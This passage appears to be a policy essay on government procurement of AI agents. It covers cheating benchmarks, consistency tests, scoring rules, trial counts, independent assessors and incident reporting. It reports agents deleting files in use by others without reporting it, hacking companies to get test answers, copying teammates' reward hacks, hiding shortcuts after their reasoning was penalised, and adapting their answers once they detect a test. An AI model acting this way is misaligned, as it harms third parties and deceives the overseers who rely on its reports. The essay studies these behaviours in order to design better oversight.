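The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes a test of this kind of cheating. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

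| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences are large enough to affect a purchase, while the differences on many capability tests no longer are. Cheating also matters outside tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also hacked companies from supposedly secure environments. An agent's tendency to cheat comes largely from its training, so a developer that reduces it for one buyer will probably reduce it for everyone.

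The contract has to define cheating, because evaluators count it differently. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any action that the rules explicitly prohibit or that goes outside the task's permitted scope. It uses another AI model to search the agents' records and treats the result as a lower bound, since the model misses some cases. NIST staff checked by hand every case of successful cheating that their own tool found, but they also warn of missed cases. If the bureau lets each bidder use its own monitor, bidders will look more honest when their monitors miss more cheating.

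The instructions agents receive also affect whether they cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A bureau that plans to use a team of agents should therefore test them as a team and should never promise to accept whatever passes a test the agents can see.

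### Right every time

The second property is consistency. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tries every question six times. If it gets c of the six right, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is

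c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / 360

One mistake in six tries lowers a question's score from 100% to 33%. A family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, so it measures how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter family score. That score also separates models that otherwise look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

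If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on just one of the four variants. So the bureau could test an agent on one photograph of a burned street a hundred times and never discover that it fails on a similar photograph taken from another angle. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in visual perception, so software that reads photographs needs testing on variants more than most software does.

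The bureau could give the same photographs to its current human assessors and require the agent to be at least as consistent as they are. Requiring perfection would be unreasonable, because people got about 91% of the original questions right, so few of them would get 16 in a row.

Kelly and colleagues also count a refusal as a failure, which is fair because their questions are harmless. Refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. A buyer would have to score unlawful requests separately, as with refusal rates.

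### Choosing between two bids

Once the bureau has its scores, it has to combine them. Suppose bid A scores 92 out of 100 on capability and 55 on safety, while bid B scores 84 and 80.

| Scoring rule | Bid A | Bid B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% capability, 20% safety | 84.6 | 83.2 | A |
| 70% capability, 30% safety | 80.9 | 82.8 | B |
| Safety minimum of 70, then capability only | Excluded | 84.0 | B |
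| Safety minimum of 70, then 80/20 | Excluded | 83.2 | B |

Under a weighted sum, a bidder can make up for poor safety with high capability. Bid A wins until safety's weight reaches a little over 24%, which is an arbitrary threshold. An official who set the weight at 20% because it seemed reasonable would have chosen bid A without realizing that the weight decided the winner.

The rule also affects what developers do before they bid. With 80/20 weights, a point of capability adds as much to the total score as four points of safety, so a developer will work on capability unless a point of safety takes at most a quarter of the effort. A minimum safety score of 70 gives the developer behind bid A a much stronger reason to improve safety, because it gets nothing unless it gains another 15 points.

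But a minimum alone gives bidder B no reason to score above 70 on safety. If a third bidder scores 85 on capability and 71 on safety, it beats B under the third rule, although B is nine points safer and only one point less capable. Under the fourth rule B still wins, because the third bidder's weighted score is 82.2, below B's. For most purchases, a minimum followed by a weighted score is probably the best of these rules.

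The bureau could also add the expected cost of serious mistakes to each bid. Suppose it expects 5,000 tasks a year, and A's agent makes a serious mistake on 2% of them and B's on 0.5%. That is 100 serious mistakes a year for A and 25 for B. If each costs about $8,000 to put right, B could charge up to about $600,000 a year more than A without costing the bureau more overall. Bidders could therefore charge more for agents that make fewer mistakes. Agreeing on the cost per mistake would be difficult, and no official will want to name a figure for some mistakes, such as sending a rescue team to the wrong street.

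### How many trials are enough

A safety score is only as good as the number of trials behind it. Suppose the bureau wants to be 95% confident that an agent makes a serious mistake on less than 1% of tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n trials without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ. The bureau needs this to be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

A vendor needs 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. Fifty perfect demonstrations are much weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would complete all 50 about 60% of the time.

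Good products can often fail this test too. An agent that fails on only 0.5% of tasks, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. With more trials, the bureau could allow a few failures and still be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is within the limit.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 1% |
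|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 46% | 5% |

With 773 trials, a really good agent almost always passes. The result depends much less on luck, so a developer has a reason to aim for 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent samples of the real work and that the vendor takes the test only once. Mistakes cluster, so testing the same photograph 299 times would not count. If the vendor can take the 299-trial test ten times, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, so the contract should allow one attempt per version. Each new version needs a new test, or at least a large part of one.

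### Penalising the admission

A safety metric can make a product less safe even as the product's score improves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a recent example. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often shows that they are about to take a shortcut. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

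During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run.

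If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, it would have admitted 89 of the first group and 80 of the second. A buyer that measured shortcuts by counting admissions would have recorded an improvement of about a tenth, although shortcuts had risen by about a quarter and unmentioned ones had risen from 11 to 46.

It was one small run, and other models might respond less strongly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) nevertheless gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A contract can follow the same principle. The bureau should count shortcuts by checking the files and maps the agent produced, and use the written reasoning only for clues. It should also ask whether the developer penalises what the model writes in its reasoning, because if so, reasoning that shows no shortcuts is weak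 evidence that the agent took none.

### Hidden tests and outside assessors

Developers can train on any question they have seen, so both new tests are mostly secret. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. The bureau could likewise publish its definitions, its pass mark and some sample cases, and keep the rest secret. Hiding more than that would leave some developers unable to work towards the standard. This is true of the framework for evaluating advanced AI that the White House announced in August 2026 but, as Hiscott and colleagues report, did not release publicly.

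A model may still detect a secret test. OpenAI has found that its newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal the test. The bureau has an advantage over most evaluators because it has records of real fires. It could build a test from one of them, using the original photographs, file names and deadlines. After awarding the contract, it could compare the agent's cheating rate in daily work with its rate in the test. A higher rate in daily work would suggest that the model had detected the test.

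Nobody using Google's experimental model through an ordinary chat window could have found that it was taking more shortcuts while disclosing fewer of them. To detect problems like this, an assessor needs access to the model's reasoning and to records of how the developer trained it, and ideally to a version without the usual filters. The federal government's new right to run automated assessments of the chatbots it buys does not by itself provide this access.

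Who hires the assessor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and other technicians rechecked a sample of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and this more honest measurement led the factories to cut their pollution.

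An AI contract could use most of the Gujarat design. The agency would pick the assessor and pay a fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. The developer would have to grant access and could remove trade secrets from the published report, but not block the findings. Pollution is much easier to measure than an AI agent's honesty, so the second team would probably disagree with the first more often than in Gujarat.

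### Incident reports and withheld fees

Once testing ends and use begins, the buyer depends on reports. The airbag fleet is a good model. NHTSA planned to send investigators to crashes, and by 1989 it knew of two airbags that had inflated in parked cars. Neither incident hurt anyone, but in one case a warning light had come on and nobody had acted on it. Design changes to both systems followed, so investigating near misses improved the product before a worse failure happened.

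A vendor will report incidents only if reporting costs less than hiding them. Suppose an honest report costs $5,000 in staff time, and the contract imposes a $50,000 penalty for each hidden incident the agency finds. Concealment is cheaper on average unless the agency finds at least one in ten hidden incidents. If the agency also fines the vendor $20,000 for each incident it reports, reporting costs $25,000, and the agency would have to find at least half of the hidden ones. Fining vendors for what they report is a mistake because it encourages concealment, as does penalising a model for what it admits.

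The reporting period should start when the vendor first has evidence of a problem. If it starts when the vendor concludes that there is a problem, the vendor can legally delay the report by investigating slowly.

Payment can still depend on safety, as long as the agency measures safety itself. On a $2 million contract, the bureau might hold back $200,000 and deduct $40,000 for each percentage point of cheating it finds in a random sample of the agent's work. Any reduction in cheating below 5% then earns the contractor more money, whereas Medicare's ACCESS programme has a threshold at which effort suddenly stops paying. At 5% or above, the contractor loses the full $200,000.

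The sample has to be large. If the true rate is 4% and the bureau checks 300 tasks, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 6%. The vendor would receive $120,000 at one end of that range and nothing at the other, for the same product. Checking 1,200 tasks halves the uncertainty. If checking that many is too expensive, the bureau should tie less money to the result.

### Promising to buy what does not exist yet

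The rules so far choose among products that developers already have. An advance market commitment is supposed to bring a new one into existence.

The best-known test of an advance market commitment came in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines suited to poor countries. Pneumococcal disease is a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. A manufacturer that met the standard received an extra payment on its early doses and in return had to keep supplying the vaccine at a capped price. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three such vaccines and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

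This is better evidence about supply than about invention. The first two vaccines, from GSK and Pfizer, were already far along when the donors signed, so the promise mainly encouraged the companies to make more doses and sell them cheaply. The promise more plausibly helped create the third vaccine, which came from the Serum Institute of India about ten years later. Finkelstein's vaccine study similarly found that companies responded to a bigger market mostly by testing vaccines they already had.

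For AI, a government might promise to buy an agent that cheats in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, whether working alone or in a team, as measured by an assessor the government chooses. The sum would have to be large. At Finkelstein's rate of about 6 cents of research per dollar of expected revenue, a promise of $100 million a year might produce $6 million of annual research. That is very little for OpenAI or Google, but it could matter to a start-up that builds tools for monitoring agents. Several governments could also pool their money, as the vaccine donors did.

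A government also risks paying for improvements that would have happened anyway. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on Kelly and colleagues' consistency measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74% without any government commitment tied to that measure. Every customer wants consistent answers, so a commitment is worth more for properties that ordinary customers don't notice or won't pay for, such as records that let an outsider reconstruct what an agent did.

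### The cost of asking

The obvious objection is expense. If an expert needs half an hour to judge each of 773 trials and costs $100 an hour, one test costs about $39,000, or 2% of a $2 million contract. If the vendor releases four versions a year and the bureau tests each one in full, the share rises to nearly 8%. For a $50,000 purchase, a single test would take more than three-quarters of the budget.

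Small buyers therefore can't do this alone. They could share tests, as many agencies do when they use NIST's face recognition results, and add a few cases of their own. Some safety is also expensive at first, as the airbags were. The Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987) reports that 1,500 more Ford sedans cost $12 million, or $8,000 each. The extra $1,050 that GAO reported for the first batch would be about an eighth of that price.

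### Fewer bidders and too few testers

Strict terms can also drive bidders away. Walberg (1968) reported that only American Motors had bid for a federal order of 3,177 sedans, less than two years after the safety list took effect. The price seems a more likely cause than the safety devices, since federal rules capped a sedan at $1,500 and the order came to roughly $1,400 per car. A government should expect few bidders if it demands a better product without paying more for it. NHTSA did pay the difference for the airbags and still got only one bidder, but GAO saw no sign that Ford would gain an undue competitive advantage.

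With AI, the number of bidders depends heavily on how strict a minimum safety standard the agency sets. The seven lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Faisal. A 10% ceiling on the cheating rate would admit Gemini 4 Neon, a 5% ceiling would exclude it, and a 1% ceiling would exclude even GPT-6.2 Sol. An agency that sets the ceiling too low gets a safer model, but from a supplier with little reason to offer a good price.

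Announcing safety requirements on a schedule helps companies prepare. The U.S. Code's *Commercial Standards For Passenger Safety Devices* (2023) gives carmakers one year and 90 days' notice of any change to the federal list. AI developers seem to need less notice, judging by the 24-point difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. An agency could announce a ceiling of 10% for this year and 3% for next year, so that a company that fails now would know what to fix. Because models improve so quickly, a minimum requirement that isn't updated will soon exclude no one.

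Weak testing capacity is a more serious problem. Agencies that struggle to write evaluation factors will not easily run 773 realistic trials or spot a model that has recognised a test. Outside testers can do much of this work, but agencies need to oversee them. Gray Swan, for example, also sells AI security products, so an agency would want to read its independence policy before relying on its rankings. Agency staff still have to decide what counts as a serious mistake in a damage map, because only they know what happens when a map is wrong. An agency that can't yet decide this should start with incident reports and a right to old versions, which need fewer specialists than a scored test.

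### What a later government can undo

A developer won't spend much on a requirement it expects to disappear. The software attestation rule was a budget office memo, and a new administration withdrew it after three years and four months. Congress first passed the car rule as a statute more than sixty years ago, and the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government* (2002) still contains it.

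The statute has probably lasted partly because it names no devices. It requires "reasonable passenger safety devices" and leaves the list to GSA, which can revise it as cars change. An AI law could likewise require agencies to test for cheating and publish the results, while letting officials set the thresholds. A hostile administration could still set very weak thresholds, but it would have to do so in public.

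Money that Congress has already set aside is harder to take back than a promise. In 2004, Congress reserved $5.6 billion for purchases over the next ten years because it wanted companies to develop vaccines and drugs against bioterrorism. An AI commitment funded one year at a time would be much less believable.

A later government could also use the tests, minimums and withheld fees that reward an agent for not cheating to get the fewest possible refusals. They would work just as well for that, and no contract design prevents it. Some of the original effect may still outlast a change of policy if it is already in the product. Ford's airbag was on sale to other customers within about a year of the first federal deliveries, and a government that lost interest in airbags could not have removed them from those customers' cars.
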